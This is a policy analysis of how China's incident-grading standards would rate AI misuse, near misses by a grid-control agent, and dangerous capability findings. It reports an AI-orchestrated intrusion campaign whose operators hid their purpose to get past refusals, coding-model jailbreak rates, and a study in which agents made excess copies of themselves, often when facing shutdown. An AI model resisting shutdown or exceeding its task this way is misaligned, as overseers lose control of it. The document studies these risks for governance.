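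If the same thing happened to thirty Chinese organisations through a Chinese provider's agent, it would fall under the network attack category. The Beijing draft *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (北京市市场监督管理局, 2025) lists a fitting sub-category, "advanced persistent threat" (APT), which means a long, well-resourced intrusion. None of the 21 sub-categories describes the attacker's tools. A victim that knew AI was involved could mention it in the free text of its report, but it often wouldn't know, because its logs record what the intruder did and not whether a person or an AI decided each step.

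The published facts don't support any grade above Level 4. Anthropic did not name the victims, and it gave no figures for stolen records, outages or recovery costs. In the sample plan of the Beijing draft guide, a break-in that leaves a backdoor is Level 4. So is an incident involving the personal information of fewer than a million people, or the sensitive information of fewer than 100,000.

The true grade could be much more severe, though. Under the CAC's grading guide, the theft of "important data" can reach any of the three higher levels, depending on the threat to national security and social stability. Important data is a legal class of data that matters to national security or the public interest. Because government agencies were among the targets, an official would most want to know whether any was stolen.

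If the attackers got into four of the thirty organisations, the CAC would receive at most four reports. It might receive none if all four break-ins were Level 4. A victim that wanted to report a Level 4 incident anyway could have trouble doing so, since Yang found that the reporting website offers only the three higher levels. The WeChat form that JETRO reproduces, however, does have a box for general (Level 4) incidents. The other twenty-six organisations fought off the attempt without harm, so they have no damage to grade.

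Only the AI provider could see all thirty attempts. Anthropic was alarmed by the scale of the campaign and how little human labour it took, but neither describes the attack on any single victim. The report form has no field that links one organisation's report to another's.

There is also a gap in reporting when misuse crosses borders. JETRO explains that the amended Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations and individuals who endanger China's cybersecurity, even if they haven't affected critical infrastructure or caused serious consequences. That covers a foreign attacker, but it does not require a foreign developer with no service in China to file a report when someone uses its model to attack a Chinese company.

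### An influence operation from China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation, probably of Chinese origin, that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". The operators used ChatGPT to write comments in several languages and posted them on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Some of the comments attacked a Taiwanese video game in which players try to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. The operators also wrote replies to their own posts to create the appearance of a conversation.

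The incident standard already covers these posts as information content, most likely false information. The platform where they appeared is the natural organisation to record them. Who or what wrote them matters little, because the category describes the material in circulation.

The grade would be Level 4 at most. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation at OpenAI, told the American broadcaster NPR that such operations had generally not gained more engagement by using AI. A fuller assessment would need the total number of views, the share that came from real people, and evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Platforms have the first two, but it may be that nobody has the third.

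Even a more successful operation would have fallen only under the general clause. The CAC's figures for reposts and views apply only when a site or platform has been hacked, and the operators of Sneer Review opened accounts and posted. JETRO's table shows that provincial or national officials can also declare that material has spread widely without relying on those figures, but this too requires a hack.

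An incident must harm "the state, society or the economy", and Chinese officials would presumably take this to mean China's. The operation used platforms that are blocked on the mainland, and some of its content defended the Party, so it's doubtful that a Chinese regulator would call it an incident. If a foreign operation posted as many comments against the Party on a Chinese platform, it would probably count as reactionary propaganda, which has its own sub-category.

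It can be difficult even to attribute misuse to the right AI provider. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was then about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that a campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI thus had good evidence of the operation even though its model had not written the posts, and the company whose model did write them may not have known about it.

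### Deepfake fraud, in private and in public

In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore joined a video call with what looked like the company's senior managers. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The director transferred more than US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, the director became suspicious and called the bank and the police. The Singapore Police Force said it recovered the money with help from the Hong Kong police.

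At least three sub-categories in the Beijing draft guide could describe this: online fraud, which is listed under information content; phishing, under network attacks; and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), under data security. A more basic objection, as with the trading agent, is that nothing happened to a network or its data, because the payment system carried out a transfer that an authorised person had ordered. If fraud against individuals falls outside the definition, as CMS believes, it is not obvious why the same kind of fraud against a company would fall within it.

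If officials did accept it as an incident, they could grade it by the loss. The first payment was worth about 3.6 million yuan, which is below the CAC's figure for Level 3, so the incident would be Level 4. The second payment would have raised the loss to about 14 million yuan and the incident to Level 3, so the grade depended on whether one employee became suspicious in time. It's also unclear whether officials should subtract recovered money, which would leave hardly any loss.

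The police account leaves out most of what an AI regulator would need: which tool made the deepfakes, whether its provider had safeguards, and whether the same group had fooled other companies.

In late 2025, sellers on Chinese platforms used AI copies of the actress Wen Zhengrong to advertise goods in livestreams. That November the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 8,700 items and acted against more than 11,000 accounts for impersonating public figures. These videos clearly belong in the information content category, as false information, infringement of rights or fraud. But the CAC gave no incident grades, and no figures for views or buyers' losses from which to work out a grade. One could treat the affair as a single incident, 11,000 incidents or a routine clean-up, and the CAC seems to have treated it as a clean-up.

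### Why public posts fit better than private help

Unlawful material that people post in public is the form of misuse that fits the scheme best. Information content is an established category, and the CAC already has measures of spread. It wrote them for hacked sites, but views can be counted whether or not a site was hacked, so an official grading a viral deepfake under the general clause could reasonably use them.

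The same measures fail to capture severity when only one person sees the output. Suppose a chatbot gives a user real help towards making a toxic agent. Only that user reads the answer, nobody reposts it, no service stops and nobody loses money. On every numerical measure in the CAC's guide, the incident would rank below a hacked homepage showing a rude slogan.

TC260's generative AI guide treats harmful answers as content incidents, so a provider that followed it could at least classify the event. Grading it is harder because the severity depends on what the user can now do and intends to do, and the provider has only the conversation to judge by.

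If the user went on to poison people, police and health authorities would take over, and the emergency would no longer be mainly a cybersecurity matter. The incident standard lists public health and public security events under force majeure, alongside natural disasters, as causes of damage to networks. An attack with a biological weapon could therefore be recorded as the cause of a network incident, for example if it left a data centre without staff.

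Fraud committed with AI's help is a little easier to grade, but only once the victim can state a loss in yuan. Before that, the provider sees only a request for a persuasive letter or a lifelike face, and most people who ask for those are not criminals.

### Do the 31 risks cover dangerous misuse?

Providers can look up which outputs count as harmful in the April 2025 national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. CNCERT and AI developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks of training data and generated content in five groups.

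| Group | Risks | Closest to dangerous misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Content against socialist core values | 8 | Promoting terrorism or violence; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | None |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; using someone's likeness without permission |
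| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | None |

None of the 31 entries mentions malware, weapons or fraud. Deepfakes fit fairly well under unauthorised use of a likeness. Instructions for a weapon can be free of any ideology, so they don't necessarily promote terrorism, and a provider would have to classify them under "other content" that the law prohibits or under danger to health. Both entries are broad enough to cover such instructions, but a company can comply with them without ever considering weapons.

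A model could probably pass the refusal test in the standard's appendix even if it answered every test question about malware and weapons. For this test, a provider builds a bank of at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. If a provider put all its malware and weapons questions under "other content" and wrote only the minimum of 20, a model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would refuse 96% of a 500-question bank.

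A second test covers all 31 risks and requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of them. A sample of 1,000 answers can therefore pass with 100 risky ones, and the test gives a biased remark the same weight as working malware. That is tolerable for harms that build up over many answers, but one complete answer about weapons could be enough to cause harm.

Disguised requests are a further difficulty. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. The group that misused Claude Code hid its purpose, so a provider following this rule would have answered many of its requests. The rule on suspending users also depends on visible bad behaviour. The standard's 2024 forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* from TC260, called for measures such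 as suspension when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider set the number.

### The warning that dropped out

The main chapters and risk list of the 2025 standard omit the 2024 document's warning about malware and biological or chemical weapons. That warning never had much force, so its omission is less of a retreat than it looks. The warning appeared in the general provisions in chapter 4, but the safety assessment TC260 prescribed covered only chapters 5 to 8. The 2024 document's list of 31 risks, which is almost identical to the 2025 list, did not mention malware or weapons either, so a provider could pass the assessment that year without asking its model any questions about them.

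In 2024 the list was "normative", a formal part of the document. In 2025 it lost some status and became an appendix "for reference", although the requirements still rely on it.

The omission probably reflects the standard's purpose. According to its introduction, it is mainly about services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, the same services that must register with the CAC. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that China's current rules are aimed at content and security harms more than at preventing catastrophes. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework does include weapons proliferation among its risks, and in July 2025 leading Chinese AI companies promised to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". But neither is binding, and neither gives providers a way to grade an incident such as a user asking for help with a nerve agent.

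## Can an event that has harmed no one be graded?

Under the incident standard, an event that harmed no one gets the lowest grade or none, however bad it could have been. China has other scales that do rate such events, one each for cybersecurity warnings, software vulnerabilities and hospital mistakes, and the nuclear industry rates near misses by how many safeguards were left.

Suppose a regional power company uses an AI agent to help run its grid. One evening the agent misreads a maintenance schedule and prepares a command that would switch off the wrong line. An operator notices and cancels it. Engineers later estimate that the command had a 1% chance of causing a blackout that would have cost 10 billion yuan. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, was

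0.01 × 10 billion yuan = 100 million yuan.

The actual loss was zero. A real loss of 100 million yuan would have been enough for Level 1 under the CAC's grading guide.

### Why the near miss has no grade

The agent's command never reached the grid, so it did not cause the harm that the standard requires for an event to count as an incident. The event therefore cannot be graded.

Other definitions are wider. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *cyber incident* to include "actual or potential jeopardy" to an information system, which could cover a near miss. The OECD uses a separate term, AI hazard, for such events.

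Suppose the company ignored the definition and graded the event anyway. The loss and the social effect would both be at step 4, the mildest. Under the 2007 rule, with *i* for the importance of the system, the grade is

min(4, *i* + 4 − 1, 4) = 4

for every value of *i*. A near miss on a provincial power grid therefore gets the same Level 4 as one at a corner shop.

The CAC's figures can't be applied to expected losses either, because they are for direct losses. In the Chinese text of the December 2023 draft guide, which set the same figure for Level 1, the incident must have caused (造成) the loss, whereas an expected loss is only an estimate of what might have happened.

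Perversely, if the company suspended the grid control system's main functions for half an hour to check the agent, that outage could itself reach the Level 3 threshold for critical infrastructure, but if it carried on without checking, it would have nothing to report.

### The category for hidden dangers

The incident standard appears to make an exception for hidden dangers (安全隐患), a category whose sub-categories are network vulnerabilities, configurations that break the rules, and other hidden dangers. A flaw can fit any of these before it has harmed anyone. The power company could use the configuration sub-category if the agent had more authority than company policy allowed, and "other hidden dangers" if it did not.

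The category usefully gives the flaw a name and a code. According to its statement of scope, organisations can use the standard for monitoring and early warning as well as emergency response. If power companies all logged their agents' faults under the same code, a regulator could at least count them.

But the category doesn't seem to let potential harm set the grade. The standard's foreword lists the main changes to the grading method and mentions no factor for possible harm or its likelihood. An unexploited flaw has caused no business loss or social harm. The annex that relates categories to levels is only guidance, so it probably can't override the grading factors.

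The category's position is odder still because the definition of an incident lists vulnerabilities and hidden dangers among the causes of incidents. A hidden danger is thus both a cause of incidents and a kind of incident.

The Beijing draft guide has the same problem. It suggests that departments write a response manual for "network vulnerability incidents", but its sample plan puts hidden dangers under routine monitoring, where staff fix them to prevent incidents. A break-in that leaves a backdoor is only Level 4, even though it leaves "serious" hidden dangers and the intruder could return to do far more damage. If departments adjust the levels, the guide says to base them on the system's importance, the loss and the social effect.

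### When a threat can raise the grade

The CAC's grading guide comes closer to counting potential harm. In Latham & Watkins' translation, one of its general clauses for Level 1 covers other incidents that pose a particularly serious "threat or impact". A threat is harm that hasn't happened yet, so the power company's near miss might seem to qualify.

The clause probably doesn't cover an event that has harmed no one, because it applies only to incidents, which must already have caused harm. The draft may also be stricter than the translation suggests, because its Chinese text joins the threat and the effect with a comma, and a reader could take it to require both.

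The clause matters more when a small harm has already occurred and a larger one may follow. If thieves copy the plans of a grid's control system, officials can take into account the blackout the thieves could cause as well as the theft itself.

China's official scale for data security incidents in banking and insurance is similar. A leak of sensitive data can be rated major if it seriously threatens several institutions and "may" interrupt their business, or relatively major if a person "may" suffer a large financial loss. Chinese regulators are therefore willing to grade by possible consequences, but only once something has gone wrong.

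A few seconds could determine whether officials can consider the harm an AI agent might have caused. If the agent had corrupted one configuration file before the operator stopped it, the company would have suffered some harm, and officials could arguably consider the blackout that might have followed. They can't consider it here because the operator stopped the agent before it did any harm.

### Rating damage that may still come

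Cybersecurity warnings have their own national standard, GB/T 32924-2016, which grades them by the importance of the protected object and the damage it may suffer. That damage includes direct losses and the cost of fending off attacks, restoring service and dealing with the after-effects.

| Protected object | Very severe damage | Severe damage | Large damage | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
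| Very important | Red | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Important | Orange | Yellow | Yellow | Blue |
| General | Yellow | Yellow | Blue | Blue |

Nine of the twelve boxes match the 2007 incident table, if red stands for Level 1, orange for Level 2 and so on. The other three are one level more serious. For example, general damage to a very important system gets a yellow warning (Level 3) if it may happen, but is a Level 4 incident if it has happened.

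In one of the standard's examples, someone publishes a flaw that gives attackers administrator rights, together with a tool that automates the attack. If this could expose passwords and bank card numbers on a large scale, the possible damage is "very severe", even if nobody has used the tool yet.

The agent's command looks grave on this scale. A 10-billion-yuan blackout gets a red warning if the grid is a very important object and an orange one if it is only important. Probability doesn't affect the colour, because the standard requires only that the damage *may* occur. A command with a 60% chance of causing the blackout would get the same colour as this one, which has a 1% chance.

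Once the operator has cancelled the command, however, that particular danger has passed, and a warning would make sense only if the agent might do it again or other companies were using the same agent. Guangyuan's city plan for cybersecurity incidents has separate chapters for monitoring and warnings and for incident response. The chapter on warnings ends with lifting the warning, which does not give the near miss that prompted it a grade.

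Chinese standards do not always use separate scales for incidents and warnings. The 2024 standard for tools that monitor critical infrastructure requires the tools to grade their warnings by the incident standard's method. The tools must also analyse how likely a threat is and how much damage it could do, but the incident scale does not include likelihood, so a warning's grade would not reflect it.

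### Rating the flaw

GB/T 30279-2020, the national standard for vulnerabilities, does take some account of likelihood. An assessor works through up to three ratings:

1. How easily could someone exploit the flaw?
2. How badly would that affect the target?
3. How much would it matter in this particular environment?

The first two give a technical grade, which describes the flaw in a given product. Adding the third gives a comprehensive grade for a particular setting. For instance, the same flaw in a remote-control program is more dangerous in a power station than on a home computer.

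Both grades have four levels, from ultra-critical to low. A vulnerability is ultra-critical if it can *easily* cause particularly serious consequences. It is medium if it can cause ordinary consequences, or serious ones with more difficulty. Ease of exploitation is thus a rough substitute for probability, and the assessor can grade a vulnerability before any attack occurs.

The power company's problem fits the standard less neatly because the agent misread a correct maintenance schedule. If an attacker could plant a false schedule for the agent to read, that would be a fairly ordinary vulnerability. Here nobody exploited anything, so "exploitability" would have to mean how often the agent goes wrong by itself. An assessor might put the problem in the standard's "others" category, which covers flaws that fit nowhere else. Because the consequence would be very serious but the chance of it is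 low, a medium or high grade seems likely.

This grade would apply to the flaw, so it would be the same if the operator had caught one bad command that evening or fifty, or if the agent had never issued any.

### Rating how far the event got

Fujian's provincial health commission has published a simpler scale for hospitals, which sorts adverse events into four classes and divides those classes into nine letter grades.

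| Class | Letter grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IV (hidden danger) | A | Conditions could lead to an adverse event, but none has occurred. |
| III (no consequences) | B | An event occurred but did not reach the patient. |
| III | C | It reached the patient and did no harm. |
| III | D | It reached the patient, and staff had to monitor the patient or intervene to prevent harm. |
| II (consequences) | E to H | It harmed the patient, with effects ranging from a temporary injury to one that required life-saving treatment. |
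| I (warning) | I | The patient died. |

For example, two drugs in nearly identical bottles on the same shelf are an A. If a nurse picks up the wrong bottle and notices before reaching the bed, that's a B. If the patient takes the drug and doctors give an antidote in time, it's a D.

The cancelled command would be a B, because it never reached the grid. If it had reached the grid and the operator had reversed it before the power failed, it would be a D. Before the agent had made any mistake, its access to the switches would be an A.

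Witnesses and logs can usually establish these facts, and nobody has to estimate a probability. Near misses and deaths are graded on the same scale, so a hospital can easily see that an error that killed someone this month also happened several times last year without hurting anyone.

The scale's weakness is that it does not measure how bad the outcome could have been. A command that might have blacked out a province gets the same B as one that might have made the lights flicker. A regulator therefore could not tell from the letters alone which near misses to look at first.

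### Rating the safeguards that were left

The International Nuclear Event Scale takes account of both the accident that could have happened and how close it came to happening. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that have no safety significance. Higher numbers mean worse events, the reverse of the Chinese levels.

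An event can be rated for harming people or the environment, for damaging the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, or for weakening "defence in depth", which means having several independent safeguards so that one failure doesn't lead to an accident. The event's final rating is the worst of the three.

To rate a loss of defence in depth, the IAEA's manual gives a method for facilities other than power reactors that is easy to follow. The assessor first works out how bad the accident could have been if every safeguard had failed, and then counts the independent safety layers that remained. A layer can be a piece of equipment or a procedure. For the worst potential accidents, those at levels 5 to 7, the basic rating is:

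| Safety layers remaining | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than three | 0 |
| Three | 1 |
| Two | 2 |
| One or none | 3 |

Smaller potential accidents get lower ratings. The assessor may then add a level for aggravating circumstances, such as a single fault that disabled several safeguards, but the rating for lost safeguards cannot exceed 3. Levels 4 to 7 are reserved for actual accidents, such as Chernobyl. A near miss can still rank above a small leak. For power reactors, assessors use a related method that also accounts for how often engineers expect the triggering event to occur.

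In 1989 a turbine fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled safety systems without releasing radiation, and the event was rated Level 3. In 2006 an electrical fault at Forsmark in Sweden stopped two of a reactor's four backup generators from supplying power. The other two worked and the reactor was unharmed, but the event was still rated Level 2.

We can apply the method to the power company by treating the 10-billion-yuan blackout as one of the worst potential accidents. If the operator was the last safeguard, the event is rated 3. If two independent systems behind the operator would also have stopped the fault from spreading, three layers remained and the event is rated 1.

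The nuclear method would also give very different ratings depending on why the chance of a blackout was 1%. The company had good safeguards if those two systems would have prevented the blackout 99 times out of 100, but it was lucky if the blackout was unlikely only because demand happened to be low that evening. The expected loss is 100 million yuan in both cases.

For AI, the difficulty is deciding whether two layers are independent. A company might have a second AI model check the agent's commands. If both models misread the same schedule in the same way, they are closer to one layer than two, and the company may not discover this until they fail together.

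### How the methods compare

| Method | What decides the result | Result for the cancelled command |
|---|---|---|
| Incident standard, 2007 rule | Harm that has happened | No grade, or Level 4 |
| CAC's figures, if expected loss counted | Probability × loss | Level 1 |
| Warning levels | Possible damage and the object's importance | Red or orange, while the danger lasts |
| Vulnerability grading | Ease of exploitation, effect and setting | Probably medium or high, if it counts as a vulnerability |
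| Hospital scale | How far the event got | Class III, grade B |
| Nuclear scale | Worst outcome and remaining safeguards | 3 with one layer left, 1 with three |

The results in the table vary widely because the methods serve different purposes. A warning helps people prepare, a vulnerability grade helps them decide what to fix first, and a hospital's classification mostly helps staff learn from mistakes. The Chinese incident grade determines who takes charge and who must report within hours. A cancelled command leaves no damage for a provincial government to manage, which is a fair reason to leave it off the Chinese scale, but not to leave it off every scale.

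### Why rate an event that did no harm?

Serious AI accidents may be rare, and near misses can reveal their causes earlier. Suppose the agent's bad commands did get through, each with an independent 1% chance of causing the blackout. The chance that fifty of them would cause no blackout is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A scale based only on consequences could therefore leave fifty commands ungraded and put the fifty-first at Level 1, even though they all carried the same risk.

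A rating would also give people a reason to act early. The power company can restrict its own agent after one near miss, but it has no duty to tell the twenty other companies that use the same agent. If a regulator knew that only one attentive operator had prevented a blackout, it could ask those companies how many safeguards they had.

Chinese regulators already accept this reasoning for physical hazards. The government of Shanghai's Putuo district (上海市普陀区人民政府) has compiled more than thirty sets of official criteria for serious accident hazards, in fields including chemical plants, fireworks, passenger ferries and hospitals. Inspectors use such criteria to identify a "major hidden danger" before an accident happens. Rating AI hazards would therefore extend an existing practice, although regulators have a much longer record of factory and ferry accidents on which to base criteria.

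### Who would believe the 1%?

The most obvious objection to using expected loss is that the probability is a guess. The CAC's loss figures show how much depends on it:

| Estimated chance of the blackout | Expected loss | Level, if expected loss counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million yuan | 1 |
| 0.2% | 20 million yuan | 2 |
| 0.05% | 5 million yuan | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 million yuan | 4 |

The chance needed for Level 1 is only twenty times the chance needed for Level 3, and experts could easily disagree by that much about an unusual mistake by a new kind of system. Testing wouldn't settle the disagreement quickly, since ruling out a 0.05% chance with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 clean runs in a realistic simulation. The 10 billion yuan is also an estimate, and a company that wanted a milder grade could lower either number.

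This is a good argument against including expected loss in the incident grade, but a much weaker one against rating near misses at all, because the hospital scale needs no probability and the nuclear method for most facilities counts safeguards instead. Inspectors' criteria also avoid probabilities, because experts decide beforehand which conditions are dangerous.

However, if the rating ignored probability and depended only on possible damage, as in the warning standard, almost any mistake by an agent connected to a power grid could be rated red, and people would soon stop paying attention to the colour. The nuclear scale handles this best of the four, since it gives a 0 to a mistake with many safeguards still in place, even when the worst imaginable outcome is terrible.

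### Too many reports

Near misses are common, and AI agents could produce many of them. If 10,000 companies each stopped and reported one bad command a week, they would generate 520,000 reports a year, several times CNCERT's caseload in 2022. Officials could miss the few important reports among the trivial ones.

Many stopped commands aren't near misses. If a company requires a person to approve every payment, and that person rejects a wrong one, the control has worked as intended. The event is worrying if the person noticed by chance, if another safeguard had already failed, or if the mistake could have been catastrophic. Counting the remaining safeguards helps separate these cases.

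Companies could also keep most of the records themselves, as long as someone reads them. A regulator has little use for 500,000 descriptions of rejected payments, but it would want to know about the cancelled grid command. Deciding which events to report would still require judgement, and a cautious company might report far more than a careless one, which would make it look worse in the raw totals. The IAEA warns against using its scale to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly for a similar reason.

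### Reasons to stay silent

A blackout is hard to hide, but only the operator may know about a cancelled command, and the only record may be in a log file. If a severe rating brought inspectors, bad publicity or a fine, the company would have a strong reason not to record the near miss. Staff might also keep quiet to protect a colleague. Rating near misses could then reduce the information available, because people who used to discuss mistakes openly would have something to lose.

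The reporting measures would do little to stop a company from hiding a near miss, even if the law counted it as an incident. Their heavier penalties apply only when concealment causes serious harm, and hiding a near miss does no immediate harm.

In the United States, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. This works partly because NASA doesn't regulate the pilots. In China, the CAC both receives incident reports and supervises AI providers, so providers might be less likely to trust it if it promised leniency.

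The present system also gives companies a reason to stay silent about near misses, because it requires them to report only events that cause harm. But if a severe rating for a near miss led directly to punishment, companies would probably be even less willing to report. They are more likely to report honestly if the rating is used mainly to decide what to investigate and whom to warn.

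## How could the discovery of a dangerous capability be graded?

The incident standard has no grade for a test finding that a model can write working attack code. Nobody has attacked anything at that point, whereas even the cancelled grid command was an event with a time and a place. Chinese institutions have other ways to rate such a finding, including a five-level risk scale and a system of warning lines for developers. California already requires large AI developers to plan for dangerous capabilities, and New York will do so from January 2027.

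### Why a capability isn't a bug

A software vulnerability is normally a mistake. Someone reports it, the supplier writes a patch and users install it. A dangerous capability is often the same skill that makes a model useful. A model that can find weaknesses in code can help a bank repair its software or a thief break into it. TC260 recognises in its 2025 governance framework that AI systems inevitably absorb such dual-use knowledge during training, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite.

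China's vulnerability standard also measures damage in the wrong place, because it rates what a flaw could do to the system that contains it, while attack code written by a model damages someone else's computers.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability usually remains. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few steps of further training can often remove the refusals from models whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Researchers have used as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Leaving the hazardous material out of the training data works better, but a developer has to do that before training, and testers usually discover the capability afterwards.

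If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still restrict access to it. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and a safer version helps only if users choose to install it. The same test result can therefore reveal a problem that is manageable in a hosted model but irreversible in one whose weights people have downloaded.

### Fifteen coding models

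For its November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It tested them for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words.

CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China gives the main figures:

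- Non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These numbers show that the safeguards were weak, but not how much the models helped, because some of the same non-experts might have found working attack code with a search engine. Tse and colleagues call this extra help "marginal risk" and regard it as minimal if a model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere.

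Writing attack code is also easier than carrying out an attack. A group including Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, tested seven leading models on PACEbench, a set of simulated break-ins. Some models exploited single, simple flaws, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. An official who had read only the CAICT report would probably have graded AI-assisted hacking more severely than one who had read only the PACEbench paper.

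Both results are already old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has since added seventeen harder scenarios to PACEbench. In August 2026, AI Safety in China reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia AI's own risk monitor, with risk indices rising severalfold. Because tests and models both change, a capability grade needs to include its date and the name of the test.

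### Agents that made too many copies

The second Chinese finding concerns agents that copy themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models at Shanghai AI Lab. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote about emergency preparedness.) Each model ran as an agent on an isolated computer cluster that resembled a company's production system. Each had ten trials in each of two settings.

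In the first setting, the agent had to keep its service healthy as requests surged. In the second, it had to keep the service available while an automated process shut down copies of the service to save resources. The instructions never mentioned replication. The researchers counted how often an agent created a copy of itself, how often it made more copies than the task required, and how many copies it made in total.

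They combined these counts into a risk score:

score = *r* × (0.5 × *o* + 0.5 × *c*)

Here *r* is the share of trials with at least one copy, *o* is the share with too many copies, and *c* is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model that copies itself only when the task calls for it gets a low score.

More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. But the results for individual models depended heavily on the setting:

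| Model | Trials with too many copies, surge in requests | Risk score | Trials with too many copies, threat of shutdown | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

A regulator who tested only the first setting would have worried about Qwen and passed Claude Sonnet 4, while testing only the second would have led to the opposite judgments.

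The finding is less dramatic than the phrase "uncontrolled self-replication" suggests. In the first setting, an agent copied itself with a standard command for adding capacity, which a human engineer might also have used. In the second, "escaping" meant starting a separate copy of the service within the same cluster. No agent broke into another organisation's computers or hid from its operators on the open internet. The concern for operators is that many agents didn't stop when they should have.

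Some of the study's details are also doubtful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped replicating when told not to use cluster resources, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in every trial. They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-32b safer under threat of shutdown, because it scored 0.70 with reasoning and 0.85 without. But without reasoning, it made too many copies in 40% of trials, so its score could not have exceeded 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.70. The two scores look swapped, which would reverse the conclusion.

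### What grade would these findings receive today?

Neither finding would receive an incident grade, because the tests harmed no one. An organisation could perhaps record either result under "other hidden dangers", but that wouldn't give it a grade.

TC260's generative AI guide comes closest to covering the coding models, because it lists sharing attack techniques as a content security incident. If a public chatbot gave a user the same code, its provider could classify the event that way, probably at Level 4 until someone used the code. But the guide is for services, and CAICT tested downloadable models. Chinese AI rules similarly focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to Concordia AI's summary of a *Science* article by legal experts.

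The guide doesn't mention loss of control, so it helps even less with the copying agents. If one of them filled a company's production cluster with copies and crowded out other services, the company could grade the outage like any other.

### TC260's five risk levels

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has a five-level scale for risks that takes into account the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of the application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

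The scale is tentative. The CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the framework as "exploring" ways to grade risk. TC260's version 3.0 still includes grading principles. The committee is also working on a more formal scale, and in July 2026 it released a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing.

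The three factors of intelligence, scenario and scale make sense for grading a system in use. Suppose a small clinic uses one of the high-risk coding models on an offline computer to tidy its spreadsheets, while a national platform offers the same model to ten million programmers. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but the scenario and scale differ, so the platform should receive a more severe risk grade.

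These criteria work less well for a newly discovered capability. A model that anyone can download has no single use scenario, and its developer may not know how many people use it. The remaining criterion, the model's level of intelligence, is an imperfect guide to danger. A very capable model whose developer kept hazardous biology out of its training data may be less help to someone planning a poisoning than a weaker model trained on that material.

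CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. That ranking helps a ministry divide its attention between kinds of risk, but a developer can't use it to decide what to do with a particular model.

### Yellow lines and red lines

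The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI links a model's rating directly to a decision about its release. It was first published in July 2025 and now also has a version 2.0 (unrelated to TC260's). The framework defines red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. One red line in the first version was lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.

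In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a companion framework for downloadable models, the document by Tse and colleagues. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Releases the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Releases in stages, or only to vetted users, or through its own servers |
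| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

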